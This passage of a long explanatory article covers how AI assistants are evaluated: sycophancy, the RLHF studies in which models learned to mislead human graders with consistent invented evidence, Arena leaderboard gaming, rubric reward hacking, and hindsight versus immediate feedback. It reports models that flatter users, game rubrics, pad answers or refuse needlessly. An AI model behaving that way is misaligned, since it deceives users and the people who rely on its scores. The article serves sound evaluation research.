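- to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

OpenAI's August 2025 safety report for GPT-5 included results from a sycophancy test, so the company had built at least one of the missing checks. Its promise that a bad result would stop a launch is harder to verify from outside, because a published score doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the score had been worse.

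OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that a bad update can get good ratings than that the thumbs signal alone caused the flattery.

### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

Users noticed the flattery within days. It would be more worrying if training on ratings produced errors that people can't see even when they look for them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

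The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each using a different reward model. The general reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and the specific one on people's judgements of arguments about this kind of story. For programming, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

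Next, 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes for each question about a story and could consult the story. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
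|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the specific reward, evaluators' judgments were worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort with the trained model, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

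Evaluators' explanations show how training changed the model's answers. Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its mistakes. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible, so checking for contradictions would have caught fewer errors. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own quick tests. One of its faulty programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed evaluators' tests immediately.

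When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people much less often. This suggests the faulty reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the effect.

The reward may have been faultier than the researchers intended. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the original code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

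They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing. The missing text therefore explains much of why accuracy had not improved in the original experiment.

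Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it's unknown whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong were more convincing than before. The code for the programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problems. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming result.

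That version includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that shortening texts is common where computing power is limited, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check long documents either. This fairly describes many real ratings, but the evaluators in their experiment had the story for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

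The disagreement is mostly about how typical the original setup was. Its result still seems likely wherever raters can't check the answer, because they can then reward only how convincing the argument is. The rerun shows that training on a reward model built from people's votes can improve accuracy when the evidence is available. Someone who asks an assistant about leftover rice or a quarrel with a friend is usually in a position closer to that of the grader who didn't have the story.

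### When leaderboard votes become the target

Developers advertise their rank on Arena, so its votes are a target too, even for those who don't train on them directly. A high rank can mislead for several reasons, and each has a different remedy.

| Cause | What the score reflects | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the model to suit voters' taste | What voters like, whether or not it is accurate | A separate check of accuracy |
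| The developer tested many versions and published the best score | What voters like, plus luck | New votes on the released version |
| Two models are almost tied | Too little information to separate them | Many more votes, or a shared rank |

The Llama 4 episode of April 2025 mainly concerned a model tuned to voters' taste. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, customised for conversation, and it took second place on Arena's leaderboard. The votes were genuine, but the public couldn't download that version. Meta released a different one, which ranked far lower once Arena added it. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the first version was customised to suit human preferences.

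*The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of 2 million Arena votes and 243 models, found that Meta privately tested 27 models in a single month before the Llama 4 release. If 27 versions were equally good, but chance moved each one's measured score up or down by a typical 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest-scoring version would look about 20 points better than it was. With three versions, the limit the audit suggests for simultaneous private tests, it would look about 8 points better. Rescoring the winner with new votes would remove this advantage but keep any real difference between the versions.

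Private testing also gives developers data. The audit estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. In one of the audit's experiments, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers see a risk of overfitting, in which a model improves on Arena-style prompts but not in general. Training on real requests might also make a model more useful, but a test with such similar prompts can't show which of these happened.

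Several of the audit's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The researchers want Arena to limit private tests, publish every score and stop developers from withdrawing bad ones. Arena's operators rejected the accusations, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. The researchers accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as letting people try a model anonymously before its release, and object mainly to hiding the scores.

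A ranking can also be unreliable even when nobody has tried to influence it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues from MIT and IBM looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking.

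| Ranking | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, public votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena, public votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena, public votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. The two decisive votes were losses by one of them to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote moves an AI model's estimated strength roughly in proportion to how unexpected the result is, so upsets like these carry a lot of weight. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, one loss lowers its estimated strength about as much as 19 wins raise it. The Decoder quotes Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, as suggesting such voters may have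 clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention.

The two-vote figure is the worst case. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the order, and the result mainly shows the two models were nearly tied. The same method reversed the top two places in a ranking of basketball teams by removing 17 of 109,892 games. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its expert judges and carefully designed questions. But expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench's ranking by a model judge was also much more robust than the public rankings. MT-bench compares only six models, so wider gaps between them may be a bigger reason.

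It takes more careless votes than planted ones to visibly change a ranking. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks, and another in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking.

Someone choosing between two nearly tied models loses little by picking the worse one. But a near tie makes private testing more useful to a developer, because 20 points gained by luck can then decide which model ranks first.

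## How can a metric be built so that bluffing and evasion both lose?

A confident error can score well on usefulness, and a vague answer can score well on accuracy because it contains nothing false. Most evaluators measure several qualities, and whether a high score on one can hide failure on another depends on how they combine the scores.

### Averages, products and gates

Suppose an evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1 on correctness, usefulness and fluency. Usefulness here means how much the answer would help if it were true, so a confident error can score highly on it.

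| Answer | Correctness | Usefulness | Fluency | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Evasion | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Plain good answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.5 |

The average gives all three answers the same score, while the product and the minimum both rank the good answer first. Changing the weights helps only partly. If the evaluator drops fluency and averages the other two scores, the good answer gets 0.80 and the others get 0.55. But a mediocre answer that scores 0.5 on both qualities would then rank below the bluff, whereas the product would rank it above the bluff (0.25 to 0.1).

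Multiplying scores suits qualities that are worth little without each other, but an answer that completely lacks a quality has to score 0 for it. On a scale from 1 to 5, a bluff that scores 1, 5 and 5 gets a product of 25 and beats a middling answer that scores 3, 3 and 2, which gets 18. If the evaluator first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, the bluff gets 0 and loses.

Scoring an answer by its lowest-rated quality suits cases where the answer is only as good as its worst quality, though this ignores differences in the other qualities. A pass/fail gate gives no credit to an answer that misses a required level. It suits requirements that nothing else can make up for, such as not giving dangerous advice. The evaluator can then use fluency to choose among the answers that pass.

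All three methods have drawbacks compared with an average when scores are noisy. Suppose each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the good answer, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.06, or 8% of its value, while that of the product is about 0.09, or 27%. An evaluator who uses products will therefore usually need more answers to reach the same relative precision. The minimum is also biased against balanced answers. If all three true scores are 0.7, the lowest measured score will average about 0.62, because at least one of the errors is usually negative. Noise hardly changes the bluff's minimum of 0.1.

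Errors add up fastest with gates. If a judge has an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing a good answer on each check, 27% of good answers will fail at least one of three checks and 65% at least one of ten. Some medical benchmarks accept this risk. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, which counts a case as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint. That makes sense when one missed step could harm a patient, but elsewhere a few reliable gates are usually better than many unreliable ones.

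### Disqualifying answers that avoid the request

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, checks whether an answer addresses the request before checking its facts. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,719 prompts, each with a document and a request, such as for a summary. An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every factual claim in it. Under that rule alone, an assistant could score well by claiming almost nothing. Asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, it could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The benchmark therefore also counts an answer as inaccurate if model judges decide that it doesn't address the request.

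The gate lowered nine models' scores by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. The margins of error were nearly 2 points, so the change of leader could be due to chance.

The effect may be small because the gate disqualifies an answer only if all three judges find it inadequate. In a test on 450 labelled answers, the judges seem to have missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the inadequate ones, based on the published error rates. Because one judge's approval is enough to keep an answer, the three together must have missed at least 81%. The same rule means they wrongly disqualified at most about 5% of adequate answers. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on factual accuracy.

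The factual check also makes mistakes. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, updated the benchmark with two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and tested them on 320 human-labelled answers. The published figures imply that 68 contained unsupported claims, and that Gemini passed 35 of those answers and GPT-5 passed 22. GPT-5 was stricter, but it also rejected 69 of the 252 sound answers.

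FACTS Multimodal, the leaderboard's test of questions about images, checks for both bluffing and evasion. People list the essential facts for each question in advance. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers at least half of them and doesn't contradict those facts, common knowledge or the image.

| Model | Covered essential facts | Contradicted nothing | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 57.3% | 46.1% |
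| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.8% | 65.1% | 41.5% |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% |

Each column has a different leader. On coverage alone, Grok 4 looks almost as good as GPT-5 mini, but about two thirds of Grok 4's answers contained a contradiction. The strict rule can also fail an answer over an error few users would mind. One answer described a mural and covered all four essential facts, but failed because it said the artist's signature was white when it was black.

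### Counting true and false claims

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, so a single pass or fail loses a lot of information. F1@K instead gives partial credit for each true claim. Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024 along with LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. A model splits each answer into separate claims and checks them against search results. If S claims are supported and N are not, the formula, as *VERISCORE* (2024) sets it out, is

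precision = S / (S + N)

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of true claims needed for full recall. The last line is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. An answer with no true claims scores 0.

| Answer | True claims | False claims | F1@K with K = 5 | F1@K with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | 12 | 18 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
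| Nearly empty reply | 2 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Good answer | 16 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The good answer scores higher whether K is small or large, but the nearly empty reply does much better when K is small. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that someone has to choose K because nobody can list every claim an ideal answer should contain. *VERISCORE* sets K to the median number of claims in the answers from all the models tested. If every model starts writing longer answers, K rises, and an answer that previously scored well loses marks for being short.

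F1@K is also fairly kind to guesses. For answers with no more than K true claims, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (S + N + K)

Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true is more than half the current score. With K = 20, the good answer gains from any claim that is more than 42% likely to be true, and the nearly empty reply gains from any claim that is more than 9% likely. A penalty of one point for each false claim would set the threshold at 50% for both. Under F1@K, a bluff scores lower than a good answer, but an assistant with little to say can still gain by guessing.

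The formula also counts trivial claims the same as important ones. An answer with two useful facts and 18 true but trivial ones gets a perfect score when K is 20. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses this by collecting relevant facts from retrieved documents, taking their importance into account, and measuring how many the answer covers (recall). Padding an answer with trivia doesn't raise recall, but the score depends on the quality of the collected facts.

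### Expert criteria with negative points

A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually with points attached. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A model judge decides which ones an answer meets, and *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives the score as

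score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

with results below 0 raised to 0. A rubric for the question about leftover rice might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says the rice isn't safe to eat | +8 |
| Explains that reheating doesn't destroy the toxin | +4 |
| Explains how to store rice safely | +3 |
| Says that reheating makes the rice safe | −9 |

An answer that meets the first two criteria gets 12 of 15 points, or 80%. A bluff that adds good storage advice gets 3 points for the advice and loses 9 for the bluff, and the total of −6 is counted as 0. An evasive reply with the same storage advice gets 3 points, or 20%.

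Negative points can be gamed if the formula gives credit for avoiding an error. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes one such formula, which adds the points of every negative criterion the answer avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all points.

| Reply | HealthBench formula | Formula with credit for avoided errors |
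|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 80% | 87.5% |
| Bluff | 0% | 12.5% |
| Evasive reply | 20% | 50% |
| No reply at all | 0% | 37.5% |

The choice didn't affect the main experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, whose rubrics had no negative criteria. But a developer who added negative criteria to penalise bluffing could end up rewarding the model for saying nothing.

Raising negative scores to 0 also gives a harmful answer the same score as an empty one. HealthBench Professional, a newer version based on clinicians' conversations, avoids this. *InclusionMed* explains that it applies the limits only to a model's final average, so a harmful answer still lowers the average. An average can also hide rare failures, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench is a third lower.

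Experts can deduct points for padding as well as mistakes. One criterion in *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for finance and law, penalises an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. How many points each criterion should carry is still a matter of opinion. *GAPS* (2025), which promotes a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's designers gave no clear reason for ranking one criterion above another. In the rice example, raising the storage advice from 3 points to 8 would raise the evasive reply's score from 20% to 40%.

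### Asking for both sides of an argument

Some questions have no agreed answer for experts to write down. To test whether Claude treats political views evenly, Anthropic uses pairs of prompts on the same topic from opposing viewpoints. In one pair, described in eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare, and the other asks for an argument that the Act weakens it. A model judge checks whether the two replies are equally detailed and engaged. Anthropic separately measures whether the replies acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

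A model fails the even-handedness comparison if it writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. But a model that refuses both requests treats them equally, so its evasion shows up only in the refusal count. Quoting the even-handedness score without the refusal count leaves out this check.

*Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic designed the test, sells two of these models and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, so it also tried GPT-5 as a judge on 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says the two judges' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies even though one was pleasant and neutral but didn't engage with the request, which is the kind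 of evasion the test is meant to catch.

The comparison doesn't check facts, so a model could invent statistics for both sides and still look even-handed. The test needs a separate factual check to penalise bluffing. Political bias also has no agreed definition, as Anthropic acknowledges in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

### Correcting for length and style

If votes or model judges favour long answers, an evaluator can estimate the size of the effect and subtract it. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a model judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, its length-controlled version fits a logistic regression, a formula for the probability of a win, using the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form,

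log odds of winning = model + instruction + w × difference in length

where w measures how strongly the judge favours length. The evaluator then sets the difference in length to zero and averages the predicted probabilities.

Suppose the model term is 0.2, the instruction term is zero, the length weight w is 0.6 and the model's answers are one unit longer than the baseline's. The log odds that the model wins are then 0.8, a win rate of 69%. Without the length term, the log odds are 0.2 and the corrected win rate is 55%.

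Correcting for length raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests that AlpacaEval's judge favoured long answers more than Arena's voters did. The higher correlation doesn't show that the corrected ranking is closer to true quality, since the voters also like long answers.

The regression needs both short and long answers from each model. If a model always gives long answers, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether each model's answers vary enough in length, and suggests prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers.

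The Arena's style control adds similar terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − w × s))

Here s is A's advantage in a feature of style, such as length or the amount of formatting, and w is that feature's estimated effect on votes. Ranking models by a and b alone then shows how they would compare if their styles were the same. LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, introduced the method in *Does style matter?* (2024), partly to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. It found that the correction changed the ranking. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

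The main objection is that this may remove credit for real quality. Suppose voters pay no attention to length but reward useful content with a weight of 0.5, and each extra unit of length brings 0.8 units of it. A regression that includes length but not content will give length a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A model whose answers are one unit longer because they are more complete loses 0.4 from its strength, as if it had padded them. Arena concedes that its analysis is observational and that positive tone, for example, may go with better answers.

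The same dispute arises over HealthBench Professional, which adjusts scores for length. *MDIA* (2026) reports that a medical assistant's answers averaged 4,383 characters, although valid clinical answers often took only 2,000 to 3,000. When the developers told the assistant to write less, its score rose with GPT-5.4 as the judge and fell with Gemini 2.5 Pro. *MDIA* recommends that clinicians check how quality changes with length, and that references that make an answer easier to verify not count toward the length penalty.

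The correction can also remove too little, since it covers only the features someone has thought to measure. Adjusting for length and formatting doesn't correct for votes won by false confidence or flattery. *Does style matter?* presents style control as a first step. An evaluator would do best to publish the corrected and uncorrected rankings side by side and check accuracy separately.

### How training can game a rubric

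Developers increasingly use rubrics as a reward in training, especially for medical or scientific questions where no program can check the answer. A rubric is more specific than one overall score, but a model can still learn to earn points without improving. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 project by Yun He and colleagues in which models learned to add long evaluations of their own answers, which misled the judge. Yun He's team then added criteria against the practice.

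In their own experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Throughout training, they measured what share of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The most common error was giving full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

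The better judge didn't fix the rubric. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to whether an answer contained something, and only 8.6% to whether it was correct or avoided something undesirable. For example, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a stock disclaimer can satisfy a criterion about consulting a doctor. However, the weights are only correlated with the decline. The panel's verdicts without the rubric may also partly reflect a bias against long answers, which Lukassen and colleagues found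 in other recent judges.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up the criteria is also part of the problem, because a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy extras. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics. They measured coverage, the kind of score that training aimed to raise, with HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. They measured appropriateness with separate criteria from physicians, such as whether the answer makes an urgent referral clear.

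| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of criteria, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

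With the ordinary sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by half, so a developer who looked only at coverage would have seen an improvement. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Making answers 42% shorter barely helped, so a length penalty wouldn't have solved the problem.

All-or-nothing groups work like the product at the start of this section. Suppose one group contains the correct decision about urgency, which the model gets right half the time, and two easy reminders, which it includes 90% of the time. With a sum, making any of the three 10 percentage points more likely adds about 0.033 of the group's credit. With a product, assuming the three are independent, the same increase adds 0.081 for the decision but only 0.045 for a reminder, so training puts more weight on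 improving the decision. A failure clause also cancels the whole group's credit if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

Partial credit for each group and a single score for the whole list did about as well, so strictness wasn't essential. The improvement came from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. Even so, every version in the table left appropriateness well below the original model's 54.1. The researchers suggest that credit still adds up across groups, and the model with rewritten groups still wrote answers more than three times as long as the original's. By contrast, training the original model to imitate example answers, with no reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3. The harm varied by subject. With the ordinary sum, a similar measure fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing.

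Other countermeasures change the rubric before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. It also regularly compares the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's, and a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the model's errors. It also deletes the passage that earned a point and checks whether the judge still awards the point. If so, the judge wasn't relying on that passage, and training may be rewarding content that isn't there.

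### Testing a metric with known bad answers

An evaluator can find many of these faults before using a metric. The method is to write a plain good answer to each of a set of questions, add several answers that are bad in known ways, and see which ones the metric prefers. For the rice question, the bad answers could be these:

| Type | Invented example | A metric it could fool |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent nonsense | "Reheating rebalances the moisture, which returns the grains to their safe state." | Perplexity |
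| Fixed generic reply | "That's an important question, and the answer depends on your circumstances." | A truth check that ignores usefulness |
| Confident error | "Perfectly safe, as long as it's steaming hot." | Users' immediate ratings |
| Needless refusal | "I can't advise on food safety." | A score that counts only harmful answers |

The good answers should be short and unformatted; otherwise they may win on style. A tie should count as a failure, because the metric then gives no reason to prefer the good answer. The evaluator should also check each type of bad answer separately, because a metric that always scores a refusal above a good answer, but handles the other three types perfectly, would still be right 75% of the time overall.

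About 100 questions are enough to find common faults. If a type of bad answer never wins or ties in 100 independent comparisons, its true success rate is probably below 3%, since a 3% rate would produce no successes only about 5% of the time. The evaluator should set the highest acceptable success rate in advance and reject the metric if any type of bad answer exceeds it. The test set also needs some questions the assistant can't answer and some it should refuse, where the good answer is an honest "I don't know" or a refusal. Otherwise a metric that penalises every refusal would pass.

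Replies with no content at all have won automatic comparisons against real answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, found that its judges sometimes gave a refusal 2 or 3 points instead of 1, especially when the refusal recited related facts. The researchers discovered this in an audit after they had fixed their plan of analysis, so they could only warn readers about it. Testing the judges on a few known refusals at the start could have revealed the problem in time.

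Evaluators can also edit real answers and see how the score changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with the original model's answers to 300 medical cases before any training. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about 1 point, which gives a rough idea of the noise in the scores.

| Edit | Sum of criteria | Same criteria in groups | Groups with failure clauses |
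|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the ordinary sum, a model could delete the key advice, mention one more item and gain about 6 points overall, if the effects add up. The researchers could see this incentive before any training. But even the grouped rewards deducted only about 1 to 2 points for deleting the most important part of the answer, so they would also do poorly on a strict version of the test.

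A metric that will guide training needs to be tested more than once, because a model may find kinds of bad answer that the test set doesn't include. The evaluator can look for these by generating many answers to each question, keeping the ones the metric scores highest, and asking experts to check them. Any new kind of failure should go into the test set. Flattery is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI approved the GPT-4o update without a release test for it.

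## Do later outcomes judge an assistant better than immediate ratings?

An evaluator who uses a test with known bad answers must decide in advance which answers are bad. The alternative is to ask the people who received the advice, either immediately, as most rating systems do, or after they have seen how it turned out.

### Two views of user satisfaction

The case for immediate ratings is that users know things an evaluator doesn't, such as what they were trying to do, what they already understood and how much patience they had. If a benchmark ranks one assistant above another but people who use both keep preferring the other, the benchmark is probably measuring the wrong thing.

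Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, take this view of voice assistants and treat users' ratings as the "gold standard". They tested 18 speech models on 40 tasks with about 16,000 items. People in the United States then had 10-minute conversations with seven of the models and rated them from 1 to 6, giving 776 ratings. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.85 with their average satisfaction ratings. GPT-4o-audio-preview and Qwen3-Omni both scored 0.575 on the benchmark, but users rated them 4.98 and 4.21. Dissatisfied users often complained of robotic speech, stilted conversation or long-winded replies, problems the benchmark did not emphasise.

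Users' overall satisfaction correlated more strongly with how effective they thought the assistant was at the task (0.78) than with how natural it sounded (0.63). Gan and colleagues then weighted benchmark items to predict satisfaction, and a set of 100 items reached a correlation of 0.98. They acknowledge that this figure is inflated, because they fitted the weights to six of the seven models in each calculation. With only seven models, the 95% confidence interval for the original correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.27 to 0.98.

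The opposing view is that a rating given before the user tries the advice measures an expectation. A traveller can tell at once whether an assistant understood a spoken request, but not whether the hotel it recommended is quiet. In simplified form,

immediate rating = actual benefit + over-optimism

An assistant can raise its immediate rating by giving better advice or by making the user expect too much of that advice. Judging a robotic voice by immediate ratings or by later outcomes leads to the same conclusion, because the unpleasant conversation is itself the harm. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about advice whose value depends on what happens after the rating.

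### A shopping adviser that pleased and misled

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the second view in a simulated shop. The assistant could see the prices and eight features of three products. The customer, played by the language model Llama-3.1-70B, couldn't see the features but had one essential requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. After questioning the assistant, the customer bought one product or nothing. The researchers scored the benefit to the customer as follows:

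- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement
- for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

A customer who paid $1,000 for a suitable television when another suitable one cost $800 would therefore score 0.8.

The researchers trained assistants on two kinds of feedback. For immediate feedback, the customer compared two assistants' service straight after the conversations. For hindsight feedback, the customer learned whether the chosen product met the requirement before making the comparison. A language model simulated the purchase and its outcome. The simulation could contain mistakes, but the assistant had nothing to gain from false promises, because promising 8K resolution didn't change the simulated television.

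When Llama-2-7B was trained by reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, customers' average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average benefit was −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase has a benefit below zero, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, average satisfaction was 0.41 and average benefit was 0.18, which reduced the gap between them from 1.68 to 0.23.

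Liang and colleagues then tested assistants based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each person chose whether to buy something and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Assistant trained on | First rating | Second rating | Benefit | Regret |
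|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings differ by only 0.05, which could easily be chance. The second ratings differ by 1.06, more than five times the standard error. A developer who collected only first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better adviser. Encouragingly, people initially liked the more honest assistant about as much as the other one.

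The shop was an easy place to use hindsight. Every purchase had a definite outcome, participants learned it within minutes, and they spent no money of their own. The researchers also told participants what to want, whereas real users may have several aims or change their minds.

### When experience doesn't correct the user

The shoppers revised their ratings because someone told them the facts. In ordinary use, people can rely on an assistant for weeks without finding out whether it helped.

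*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 experienced programmers working on their own projects. Researchers at METR, an AI testing organisation, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

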